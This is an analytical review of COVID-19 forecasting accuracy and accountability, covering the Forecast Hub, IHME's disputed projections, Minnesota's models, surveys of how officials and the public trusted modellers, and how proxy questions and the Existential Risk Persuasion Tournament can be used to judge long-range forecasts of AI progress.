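Both mechanistic and statistical models were among the top performers in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation. A mechanistic model simulates the spread of infection. It usually divides the population into groups, such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed (recovered or dead), and calculates how many people move from one group to the next each day. A statistical model predicts from patterns in past counts without representing transmission.

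*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) classified 61 models from the Hub by hand and compared the errors of 490,210 forecasts of deaths, made up to March 2021. It scored only the central estimates, not the ranges. Up to about four or five weeks ahead, statistical models and ensembles did better than ordinary mechanistic models. At longer horizons, the ordinary mechanistic models did better. Mechanistic models that reset their starting point did best on average at both short and long range. These models adjust the simulated number of infected people to match the latest data before forecasting, so that past errors do not carry over. Only 9% of the models did this.

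These are correlations, and the modellers who reset their starting points may simply have been more skilled. The researchers therefore built a small model of their own, SEIRb, and removed one feature at a time. Its main addition to a standard mechanistic model is that people become more careful as deaths rise:

*β* = *β*₀ × *w* / (1 + *αf*′)^*γ*

Here *β* is the rate of transmission, *β*₀ is the rate when nobody is worried, *w* adjusts for the weather, and *f*′ is the death rate people have recently perceived. The constants *α* and *γ*, fitted separately for each state, determine how strongly people respond. If *γ* is 1 and deaths rise until *αf*′ reaches 1, transmission halves.

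SEIRb did worse than most of the Hub's models without this behavioural response, but with it beat the median of all the models and ranked second at horizons beyond five weeks. Resetting helped up to about eight weeks ahead, and the weather adjustment helped mainly at longer range. The researchers built SEIRb after the events, and they accept that hindsight probably helped them, even though they fitted the model only to data available at each forecast date.

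The same mechanism explains why so many teams failed to beat the "no change" baseline. When each infected person infects more than one other on average, deaths rise, people take precautions and transmission falls. When each infects fewer than one, deaths fall, people relax and transmission rises again. This pulls the epidemic towards the point where each infected person infects exactly one other and weekly deaths stay level, so a baseline that predicts no change can reflect a good deal about how people behave.

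Using data beyond counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths helped less than one might expect. Of the seven best individual models of deaths, four used such data, for example on mobility or demographics, and three did not. Reich and colleagues found that digital surveillance data improved case forecasts modestly, mostly when cases were stable, and that the improvement often vanished when cases rose quickly.

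The Hub's archive shows which forecasts were accurate much better than it shows why. Teams changed their methods along the way and described them briefly, and nobody ran the same model with and without a given feature in real time. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1 succeeded because of its data, its component models or its hand-set weights. Simulated epidemics reduce this problem, because a researcher can run every model on the same outbreaks. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* reports a test of 14 models done this way, over one and two weeks. None was consistently the best, and each ranked best at some point and worst at another.

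### Experts and crowds

People made forecasts before most models were available. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week, and the researchers averaged their probabilities with equal weights.

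In mid-March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and nearly an even chance of more than 250,000. The reported total was 336,802. The central estimates in five surveys were all too low, ranging from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, but the outcome fell within all five stated ranges. A computational model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

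Those ranges were very wide, though. The first ran from about 6,000 deaths to several hundred thousand or more, which would be of limited help in deciding how many ventilators to order. On weekly cases, the pool's central estimates were on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and about right in the next nine, after the organisers had begun giving the experts feedback on their earlier forecasts. All 13 counts fell inside the 90% ranges. The narrower 80% ranges did less well. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* reports that in the survey of 16–17 March, the experts' 80% range for cases by 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, while the actual count was 139,061.

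The pooled forecast performed much like the Hub's ensemble. It ranked in the top half of the experts on 36 of 44 questions but was rarely the best. Individual experts' accuracy varied so much from survey to survey that giving more weight to those with better past scores did not significantly improve the pooled forecast.

In one set of questions, experts estimated the share of infections that testing had detected, which nobody could observe directly. Their central estimates were between 6% and 16%, which agreed with the computational models of the time. A year later, researchers estimated that there had been a hundred to a thousand times as many infections in early March as either the experts or those models had estimated. The experts probably relied on the models, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. Ordinary scoring could not have revealed the error, because there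 was no count to check the estimates against.

Two later studies compared a crowd of ordinary volunteers and experts with an ensemble of models on the same questions. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) used forecasts collected through a web application for 21 weeks from October 2020. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise for 13 weeks in summer 2021. The table shows the crowd's error two weeks ahead divided by the ensemble's, so a figure below 1 means the crowd did better.

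| Study and scale | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, ordinary scale | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, ordinary scale | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, logarithmic scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The German and Polish results suggest that human forecasters and models have different strengths. People had read about the partial lockdown announced in Germany on 2 November 2020, and their forecasts adapted fastest when cases stopped rising. Models were better at calculating how many deaths would follow from cases already reported. But the human forecasters were badly overconfident, and their 90% ranges for cases four weeks ahead contained only 38% of outcomes.

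In the UK, the winner depended on how the evaluators measured error. On the ordinary scale, a forecast of 200 cases when 100 occur is twice as bad as a forecast of 50. On a logarithmic scale, they are equally bad because each is wrong by a factor of two. The crowd tended to forecast more cases than the models did. This greatly worsened its score on the ordinary scale when cases suddenly fell in July, but improved its score on the logarithmic scale while cases were rising. Both scales are defensible, so an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose the winner. The UK tournament had announced that it would use the logarithmic scale to award its prizes.

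Expertise made little difference in the UK study. Self-described experts did slightly better than other participants at forecasting cases, while which group did better on deaths depended on the scale used for scoring. Two weeks ahead, a forecast that combined both groups scored better than either group's forecast. *Chimeric forecasting*, a review of the pandemic's projects on human judgement, reports that an earlier British survey found a clearer advantage for experts.

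The German and Polish crowd and the UK crowd were both small. The German and Polish forecasts came from a median of six people, and only two people, both study authors, took part every week. The UK organisers added cash prizes, a leaderboard and weekly emails, which raised the weekly median to 17, but most of the 90 participants still submitted only once. Building an ongoing track record requires people to keep forecasting, and few volunteers did so even when they could see their scores within weeks.

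### What still runs in 2026

The CDC's influenza contest, FluSight, has resumed and now follows much the same design as the COVID-19 hub, with weekly forecasts of hospital admissions, a median ensemble and scoring by relative WIS. For the 2025–26 season, 34 teams submitted 53 models, and 39 forecast often enough to be scored. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), published on 30 September, ranks the ensemble seventh. The ensemble was one of 12 models that beat the baseline nationally, in every state and in Washington DC. The CDC still uses it in public messages about the season.

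Forecasts still miss changes in trend. Flu admissions rose sharply in late December 2025 and fell in mid-January 2026, and the ensemble's 50% and 95% ranges missed both changes. A German hub had similar trouble. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that many models predicted too flat a curve and too early a turn, for example placing the peak in hospitalisations for severe respiratory infections in late January when it came in mid-February. The hub's ensemble was again among the best performers but did not consistently beat the individual models.

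The CDC also kept its COVID-19 hub, but much of what the public now sees about COVID-19 describes the present. In September, Rivers (2026) cited estimates in *Outbreak Outlook* from the CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics of whether infections were growing or shrinking in each state. She combined them with test results and emergency visits to judge that the summer wave was at or just past its peak, which she qualified with "if I'm correct".

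## Whether forecast errors changed whose advice was trusted

The Forecast Hub's directors withdrew their own failing case forecasts, but a forecaster is accountable only if other people respond to a bad record too. During the pandemic, other modellers, the officials who used forecasts, the press and the public could all have responded.

It is hard to show that an error reduced trust in a forecaster. Ideally, a researcher would measure trust before and after the error and compare the change with that for a rival who had not made it. Most of the evidence is much weaker, coming from news reports and from interviews and surveys in which people recalled what they had relied on months or years earlier.

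### The IHME model

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published projections of deaths and hospital demand for every US state over the next four months. Deborah Birx cited the model at a White House briefing on 29 March. Schroeder (2021) reports in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that the model's results closely matched the government's in-house predictions and that it soon became one of the most relied-upon models in the country.

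IHME's central estimate at that time was 81,114 deaths over four months, with a 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, an April 2020 report first published by the medical news outlet STAT, explains how IHME produced such figures. Most epidemiologists simulate how infected people pass a virus to others. IHME instead took the rise and fall of deaths in Wuhan and in 19 cities in Italy and Spain, and worked out where each part of the United States stood on that curve. This method assumed that American restrictions would work as well as those abroad.

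*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts with the deaths that states reported. On the first four days checked, reported deaths fell outside the forecasts' 95% ranges in 73%, 67%, 76% and 51% of states. A University of Sydney press statement of 14 April 2020, *US COVID-19 deaths "poorly predicted" by IHME model*, gave the figure as 70%. The table shows how the forecasts performed as IHME revised the model.

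| Version of the model | Days checked | States inside the 95% range, one day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 March – 2 April | 24–49% |
| April revisions | 4–29 April | 74–100% |
| Major revision | 2 May | 45% |

Coverage improved in April mainly because IHME made the ranges much wider. The central estimates did not become more accurate. Coverage fell sharply when IHME narrowed the ranges again in May.

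Next-day counts are a harsh test for a model meant to forecast months ahead, because they depend partly on when local offices report deaths. On 30 March, deaths came in below the 95% range in 47% of places, and a day later they came in above it in 51%. That looks more like erratic reporting than a steady bias, although a 95% range ought to allow for that. The choice of data doesn't explain the errors either, because Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, scored the New York forecasts against the same newspaper counts that IHME had used to build them. For forecasts made in the last week of March, up to 14 days ahead, 46% of outcomes fell outside the 95% ranges. IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds in New York were also poor. Every range it gave that week for 1 April missed the actual number, although the ranges were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. In late April,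 the model predicted that the state would need no intensive-care beds by mid-May.

In early April IHME cut its central estimate of total deaths to about 60,000. Its director, Christopher Murray, credited social distancing. By 4 May the official toll had passed 68,000, and IHME raised its projection to 134,000 deaths through August. Murray attributed the increase to people moving about more as states reopened.

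Ruth Etzioni, who builds disease models at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, disputed both explanations. *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (Etzioni, 2020) points out that IHME had rebuilt the model before the May announcement. The new version combined curve fitting with a mechanistic approach and let deaths fall more slowly after a peak, a change she thought could by itself account for a substantial part of the increase. Her evidence was Washington State, where policy and movement had changed little during April. The old version projected that the state could reopen safely by 28 May, but the new one did not. IHME's written update said that both the new method and increased movement could explain the higher figure, but headlines mentioned only the movement. No outcome can count against a model if its modellers attribute every rise or fall in its projections to the public's behaviour.

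### IHME's defence

Schroeder argues that critics misread the 60,000 figure. IHME's web page was headed "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". The model assumed that every state without strict restrictions would impose them within seven days and keep them until 30 May. Many states never did, so Schroeder holds that the death toll cannot prove the projection wrong. By the end of May, 107,000 people had died. If the projection was right, about 47,000 of those deaths resulted from the failure to impose strict restrictions. On this reading, the White House misused the model when it cited the results to support a short extension of much weaker measures. Schroeder, a philosopher, discloses that he was once a visiting fellow at IHME and has published with Murray.

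IHME's own statements weaken this defence. Murray answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast", and he expressed surprise that most states had not imposed the restrictions the model assumed. IHME's website also described the model as a way to help hospitals prepare for the coming weeks, and hospitals needed a forecast to do that. Schroeder accepts that IHME could have explained the model better.

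Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, offered another defence, telling STAT that the shifts in its projections were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". In mid-April IHME projected 68,000 deaths by 4 August, with a 95% range from about 30,000 to 176,000. Even the toll at the end of May was inside that range. But a range this wide is hard to plan with, and the White House and the press mostly repeated the central figure.

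Neither defence explains the early failures. Most people who died on 31 March had caught the virus weeks before, so a governor's later refusal to close businesses cannot explain why a 30 March forecast of those deaths was wrong. And the ranges themselves failed in that test.

### What modellers and reporters made of it

Other modellers quickly turned against IHME, but not only because of its errors. In mid-April, before deaths passed the 60,000 projection, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told reporters that most people in his field did not think the model well suited to projecting COVID-19 deaths. Researchers in London complained that it had "no epidemiologic basis". They objected to the method, mainly because it did not simulate transmission. Purely statistical models later did well at short range in the Forecast Hub, however, so the lack of simulated transmission was a poor guide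 to accuracy in general, and the problem with IHME's model was the particular curve it used.

The studies that documented the errors are also less independent than they look. Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner worked on both evaluations described above. John Ioannidis of Stanford University joined them on the New York evaluation, and the three also wrote a broader attack on epidemic forecasting. Their calculations are easy to check, but the studies do not provide confirmation from several separate groups.

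IHME's later record was mixed. A rival team reported in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) that its own model had predicted state deaths 12 days ahead more accurately than IHME's on all six dates it compared, from May to September 2020. The gap was 12% on the first date and 66% on 25 August. This is weak evidence, because developers tend to win comparisons they choose themselves. The Star Tribune's *Competing models at start of pandemic hurt public's trust* (2021), which checked only Minnesota, was more favorable to IHME's later forecasts. It reported that IHME first projected 301 deaths in the state by 4 August 2020, and 1,654 people died. IHME's June forecast for 1 October was 1,797, against an actual 2,036, and its late October forecast for 1 February 2021 was 6,084, against 6,202.

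The IHME model remained well known. When researchers in North Carolina interviewed local decision makers between October 2020 and February 2021, they used it as an example to explain what a COVID-19 model was.

The press criticised IHME's model harshly. Schroeder cites a Politico headline that blamed "overly optimistic" modelling for distorting the Trump administration's response, and a Vox headline that asked why anyone was still listening to a model that kept being wrong. But two headlines don't show that reporters consulted IHME less afterwards. Reporters also didn't hold every model to the same standard. The STAT report that criticised IHME described a Massachusetts Institute of Technology model as "pretty much on the money". That model predicted that US cases would level off at about 600,000 that week, when the count was already 650,000 and new cases were holding steady.

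*Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of news and social media on the island of Ireland, found numerous articles that stressed that scientific findings were provisional. Readers who expect projections to change may judge a modeller less harshly for changing one, but the study did not test this.

### The critics' own forecasts

In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner made the most direct complaint about accountability. They wrote in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic forecasting had continued to thrive "perhaps because vastly erroneous predictions typically lacked serious consequences". They recalled that modellers had once projected between 3,100 and 65,000 UK deaths from swine flu, which killed 457 people there. They were surprised that officials still gave such work much credibility.

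Some of their COVID-19 examples are stronger than others. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had cited projections that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, and on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. But New York had gone into lockdown, so some of the gap may be due to measures that the projections prompted. The error in a projection for Georgia is harder to excuse, because the state did reopen, as the projection assumed. Modellers at Massachusetts General Hospital projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the reopening, and 896 people died.

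Ioannidis and colleagues blame poor data, unrealistic assumptions, undisclosed methods and groupthink, among other things. They also suspect that extreme forecasts are more likely to reach the public. If so, the forecasts people remember would look worse than the average forecast. They consider some of these problems impossible to fix. More practically, Chin and colleagues propose that every model pass performance tests, specified in advance as in a clinical trial, before officials see its results. By then the Forecast Hub was scoring models in real time, but it did not require teams to pass a test before publishing their forecasts.

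Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that the critics had left out a forecast of their own. On 9 April Ioannidis had estimated that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States "this season". Ioannidis had said the estimate was based on limited testing data, and Gelman did not fault him for making it. But Gelman thought that someone who writes about erroneous predictions should mention his own and reconsider the assumptions behind it. He also thought it unfair to treat IHME's flaws as typical of more serious models. He defended the Imperial College modellers, one of whom he had worked with, against a columnist who had called the upper ends of their past ranges failed predictions.

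In *On single point forecasts for fat tailed variables* (2020), Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, argues that forecasting pandemic deaths with a single number is a mistake, even if the number turns out to be right. He considers these deaths extremely fat-tailed, which means that a few enormous events account for most of the harm and an average of past events is little help in predicting the next one. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) contrasts the two men's views. Ioannidis considers forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objects to basing decisions on single-valued forecasts at all.

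Ioannidis and colleagues answer that Taleb's evidence, a list of 72 major epidemics, has severe selection bias. Thousands of outbreaks that killed a thousand people or so went unrecorded, so a list of famous ones makes the typical outbreak look far deadlier than it is. This is a fair objection to using the list to estimate the danger of a new virus. It is a weaker answer to Taleb's point about planning, because a government that prepares only for the typical outbreak will be unprepared for a much deadlier one.

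The dispute matters for accountability because the two sides would judge a forecaster on different evidence. Someone who shares Ioannidis's view would check the central estimate against the death toll. Someone who shares Taleb's would ask whether the forecaster had warned of the worst plausible outcome, and would forgive many false alarms. Ioannidis's estimate of under 40,000 deaths was clearly wrong within weeks by the first standard. Forecasters still gave him a hearing. The institute published his critique two months later, with a final version in August 2020. This fits his own claim that bad predictions have few consequences, though it is only one case, and a journal can have good reasons to publish a critic who has been wrong.

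### A governor changes models

Cuomo said on 24 March 2020 that he operated on facts, data and projections. Two months later, Chin and colleagues note, he said of the early experts' models, "They were all wrong", and said he was out of the business of guessing. At least in words, he had lost trust in the forecasters, and he attributed this to their errors. But he dismissed them all alike, and a team earns no more trust by being more accurate than its rivals if officials blame them all equally.

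Early in the epidemic, modellers at the University of Minnesota and the state health department used a simulation to project how many Minnesotans would die by August 2020. They projected 74,000 deaths without any measures and 50,000 with measures to limit social contact. Governor Tim Walz used the higher figure when he announced a stay-at-home order on 25 March 2020. By July 2021, nearly 7,700 Minnesotans had died of COVID-19.

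State leaders told the Star Tribune that people had misunderstood the model's purpose. Jan Malcolm, the health commissioner, said it was built to compare ways of slowing the virus, not to predict how many people would die by a given date, and that neither she nor Walz had explained this well enough. She also said it had focused attention on intensive-care beds. This defence is sound for the 74,000 figure, which was for a policy Minnesota did not follow, but weaker for the 50,000 figure, because the state did limit contact. Eva Enns, a leader of the modelling team, said the model had relied on early data from Italy and China and had not accounted for the many people without symptoms, so it overestimated how many would need hospital care. One scenario in the second version projected 21,800 deaths over 12 months, with a range of 9,900 to 36,000, and even the low end was too high.

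Walz came to rely on another model, which leaders at the Mayo Clinic, a large medical centre in Minnesota, had offered him in spring 2020. He used its short-term forecasts to decide when to tighten and ease restrictions. In spring 2021 he ended a mask mandate earlier than some people expected. He later said that Mayo's forecasts of hospital demand had been accurate "almost to the person".

This is perhaps the clearest case from the pandemic of an official shifting his reliance towards a more accurate forecaster. But the models differed in more than accuracy. Mayo offered short-term forecasts, which are easier to get right and were closer to what Walz needed by then, and its leaders had approached him personally. He also kept using the model after it badly underestimated the autumn wave. On 30 September 2020 it predicted that the wave would peak in mid-October with no more than 500 people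 in hospital. The wave peaked a month later, with more than 1,400.

Minnesota's officials also kept using the first model. Stefan Gildemeister, the state health economist, told the Star Tribune that a bruised thumb is no reason to throw away a hammer. The officials never released the fourth version they had promised, but they kept running simulations in private, which they said tracked the epidemic much more closely. Nobody outside the government could check this claim, so it could not restore the modellers' public reputation.

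Politicians could also choose a model because it supported their position. Andy Slavitt, who later advised President Biden on COVID-19, accused President Trump of "model shopping" for promoting IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths while calling for Minnesota's restrictions to be lifted. A politician who chooses models this way may find an inaccurate one useful, at least until events show it was wrong.

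### What officials say they relied on

Several studies have asked officials why they trusted some forecasts and not others. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) published the largest, *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, which combined a survey of 143 people from 46 countries with 13 interviews. They conclude that confidence often depended less on statistical sophistication than on familiarity with the modellers, the credibility of their institutions and shared understanding, particularly in poorer countries.

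This does not show that relationships mattered more than accuracy, because a model's sophistication is different from its accuracy. The survey asked about the accuracy of earlier forecasts under the heading of track record. The table shows the share of respondents who said that each factor gave them confidence in a forecast. Where track record was not among a group's top answers, the table gives the highest share it could have had, given its ranking.

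| Countries by income | Respondents | Modellers' earlier work | Direct contact with modellers | Track record of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 76% | 68% | below 68% |
| Upper-middle | 12 | 75% | 92% | below 75% |
| Lower-middle | 35 | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| Low | 13 | 62% | 46% | 38% |

In lower-middle-income countries, respondents chose track record slightly more often than direct contact. Track record was also among the top answers in low-income countries, though only five people (38%) chose it there. In richer countries other factors ranked higher, but respondents could choose several, so track record may still have mattered to many of them. The most popular answer in three of the four groups was knowledge of the modellers' earlier work, which is ambiguous because an official may know that the work was accurate or may just know the modellers' names.

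The interviews more strongly support the importance of local ties. Some respondents in poorer countries described active resistance to foreign models, which they saw as imposed without consultation and out of touch with local data. An official in Iceland said that senior decision makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". Someone who can answer that in a meeting has an advantage over a more accurate team that sends a paper. But the respondents were recruited largely through professional networks and were recalling events from up to five years before.

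Forecast errors made some American officials trust modellers less. Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, interviewed 23 staff of state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Some said that inaccurate or inconsistent predictions had made certain pandemic models unusable, and the researchers report that this left a lasting general scepticism. One state employee thought that officials did not trust forecasts mainly because they were unfamiliar with them, but that the distrust was justified because COVID-19 forecasts were "still not very good".

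The same interviews show why accuracy and local relevance are hard to weigh against each other. Modellers often pool data from several counties to get enough cases for a reliable estimate, but the result may not be useful to any one county. If they model a small county separately, the forecast is relevant but too erratic to trust. Rural officials who complain that a model is not local may therefore be describing the same problem as those who complain that it is inaccurate.

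*Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina* (Johnson, Biddell and colleagues, 2022) examined 19 interviews with decision makers, from sheriffs to school superintendents. A few had relied on national models, especially IHME's, for early decisions because they had nothing local. One public health official recalled hospital executives looking at IHME's model and lobbying the governor for a stay-at-home order. Similarly, Chin and colleagues found that in New York only IHME offered early daily forecasts of intensive-care beds. An official with only one model to choose from can respond to its errors only by doing without it.

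Five of the 19 people interviewed in North Carolina said they depended on someone trained to interpret models. A few used only models that their local health director had approved. One county official said that nobody there had tried to vet the data, and that they had assumed the health director's sources were trustworthy. Others used models as a "gut check" on what they already believed, so they may have trusted a model because it matched those beliefs. The interviewees also worried about accuracy, particularly when models gave different results. Only one interviewee, a health director, complained that statewide models did not fit local conditions.

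Nixon, Truelove and Gardner (2026) reported more favourable results in *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19*, based on a survey of 112 Americans in autumn 2023. Users overwhelmingly rated data and models as useful. Of those asked about working directly with researchers, 70% said it had improved their understanding of the situation, and more than half said it had directly affected their decisions. However, only 30 of the 112 were primarily users, and half of those had also helped to build models. Nixon and colleagues also say trust in modelling fell when predictions seemed wrong, but they take this from an earlier article and did not measure it.

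They also found that only a third of the modellers who worked with officials or other users heard whether and how their work had been useful, so the rest had little chance to learn from their users. A quarter of users thought that politics mainly dictated decisions. Where that was true, a better forecasting record would have made little difference.

Official endorsement could also lead people to trust weak forecasters. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* warns that listing case models on an official website risks giving them undeserved authority, because most could not beat a "no change" baseline. When the CDC stopped posting case forecasts, it dropped all teams at once, including the few that had beaten the baseline.

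### The public

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, believes that opposition to masks and business restrictions in the state stemmed partly from Walz's use of the 74,000 figure. When deaths fell far short of it, critics cited the gap as proof that health officials had been dishonest. His explanation is plausible, but it is one expert's judgement. Opposition to restrictions also grew in states whose governors had never used such a projection, and nobody has measured how much the error added to it in Minnesota.

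McCabe and Donnelly (2023) surveyed the UK public in July 2021 for *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*. The respondents were 504 members of an online panel, chosen to resemble the population, and 202 people reached through Twitter. They rated the reliability of modelling as a basis for health policy from 1 to 10 and said how far they trusted the government's health advice. They answered each question twice, once for the pandemic and once for the time before it.

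| | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of modelling, panel | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Reliability of modelling, Twitter | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| No trust in government advice, panel | 10% | 25% |
| No trust in government advice, Twitter | 10% | 38% |

The Twitter group's rating of modelling rose, but by too little to rule out chance. Neither group's opinion of modelling fell, though, while many people lost all trust in the government's advice. Many respondents said they trusted the scientists but not the politicians. If that was typical, modellers avoided much of the blame for what went wrong, whether or not they deserved it.

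The comparison over time is weak because people gave both answers in the same sitting, more than a year into the pandemic. In the panel, 62% said they had not been aware of this kind of modelling before COVID-19, so many were rating how reliable it had been before they had heard of it. The survey questions were also about modelling in general, and a person could rate that highly while still distrusting a team whose projection had failed.

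McCabe and Donnelly also asked how people felt when official advice changed because of new scientific evidence. In the panel, 44% said this made them trust the advice more, and 13% said less. Several wanted the new evidence explained and its source given. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry in November 2023 that officials must take "great care" in presenting modelling to the public, and present it differently from raw data. People may be less forgiving in practice than they are in a survey, particularly when a projection more than doubles after deaths have exceeded it, as IHME's did in May 2020.

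## Using questions that resolve soon to judge forecasts that resolve late

Officials deciding whether to trust a COVID-19 modeller could compare the modeller's forecasts with deaths a few weeks later, but nobody in 2026 can check a forecast about 2040. One substitute is a proxy question, which resolves soon and should help show who is right about a question that resolves late. For example, two people who disagree about when AI will automate most work might both forecast next year's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems.

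### When a proxy question is informative

A proxy question helps an observer choose between two long-range views only if those views give its outcome different probabilities. Bayes' rule shows how far the outcome should move the observer:

odds after = odds before × P(outcome | view A) / P(outcome | view B)

The odds are the chance that view A is right divided by the chance that view B is right, and P(outcome | view A) is the probability of the outcome if view A is right. Statisticians call the fraction at the end a likelihood ratio. If this ratio is 1, the observer learns nothing about which view to believe, even if the outcome surprised everyone.

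Suppose one camp expects AI to automate most work by 2032, another expects this around 2060, and an observer gives each a 50% chance of being right. Both camps expect AI to improve at programming tests at about the same rate. They disagree about how soon businesses will find AI useful, so their forecasts of AI companies' revenue differ.

| Outcome next year | Early camp's probability | Late camp's probability | Belief in early camp if it happens | Belief in early camp if it does not |
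|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score above 80% | 60% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Revenue triples | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

A high benchmark score moves the observer by only two percentage points, while a tripling of revenue moves her by 30.

The benchmark case resembles a real disagreement between Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, whose views are contrasted by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research. Erdil expects transformative AI much later, and a crucial reason is that he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of progress towards it. Someone with Erdil's view can expect scores to rise as fast as Lifland expects, so rising scores will not settle their disagreement.

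Asking more questions helps less when their outcomes are correlated. If five independent outcomes each favour the same camp by 1.5 to 1, together they favour it by 7.6 to 1. But a single new model can raise the scores on five benchmarks at once, so five benchmark results may provide little more evidence than one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another approach is to check whether people who forecast well in the short run share a view of the long run. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made this possible. Its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, who had been selected for very high accuracy in past tournaments. They forecast outcomes ranging from benchmark scores to existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable disaster) and tried to persuade one another.

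By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| AI outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
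| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on the same general improvement in language models, so it is safer to use a ratio nearer to 3 to 1, which is about what a single outcome provides. This evidence is about the speed of progress, so it supports the experts' view of the danger only to the extent that faster progress makes AI more dangerous.

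The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecasts were more accurate than individuals' forecasts.

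The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results on these 38 questions therefore don't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about extinction.

That is much weaker than showing that skill and views of risk are unrelated. A score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck dilutes any correlation. The usual approximation is

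observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If it were 25%, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from chance. The questions also covered many subjects, and an error about the price of hydrogen is a poor guide to someone's judgement about AI. Nor did the organisers choose all the questions to separate people who feared extinction from people who did not.

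A deeper doubt is whether forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that first identified superforecasters used questions that resolved quickly, about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. They acknowledge that nobody had tested whether the same skill extends to rare, extreme events, such as human extinction this century.

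The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. If he does not, an observer who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should raise the superforecasters' chance only to 52%. Observers will probably learn very little from a question like this, although it can reveal that a view is badly wrong.

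### How accuracy changed over 25 years

Only old forecasts can show whether people who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones, and few old forecasts are usable. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes Luke Muehlhauser's review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to judge, the information needed to check them could be hard to find, and forecasters rarely gave probabilities.

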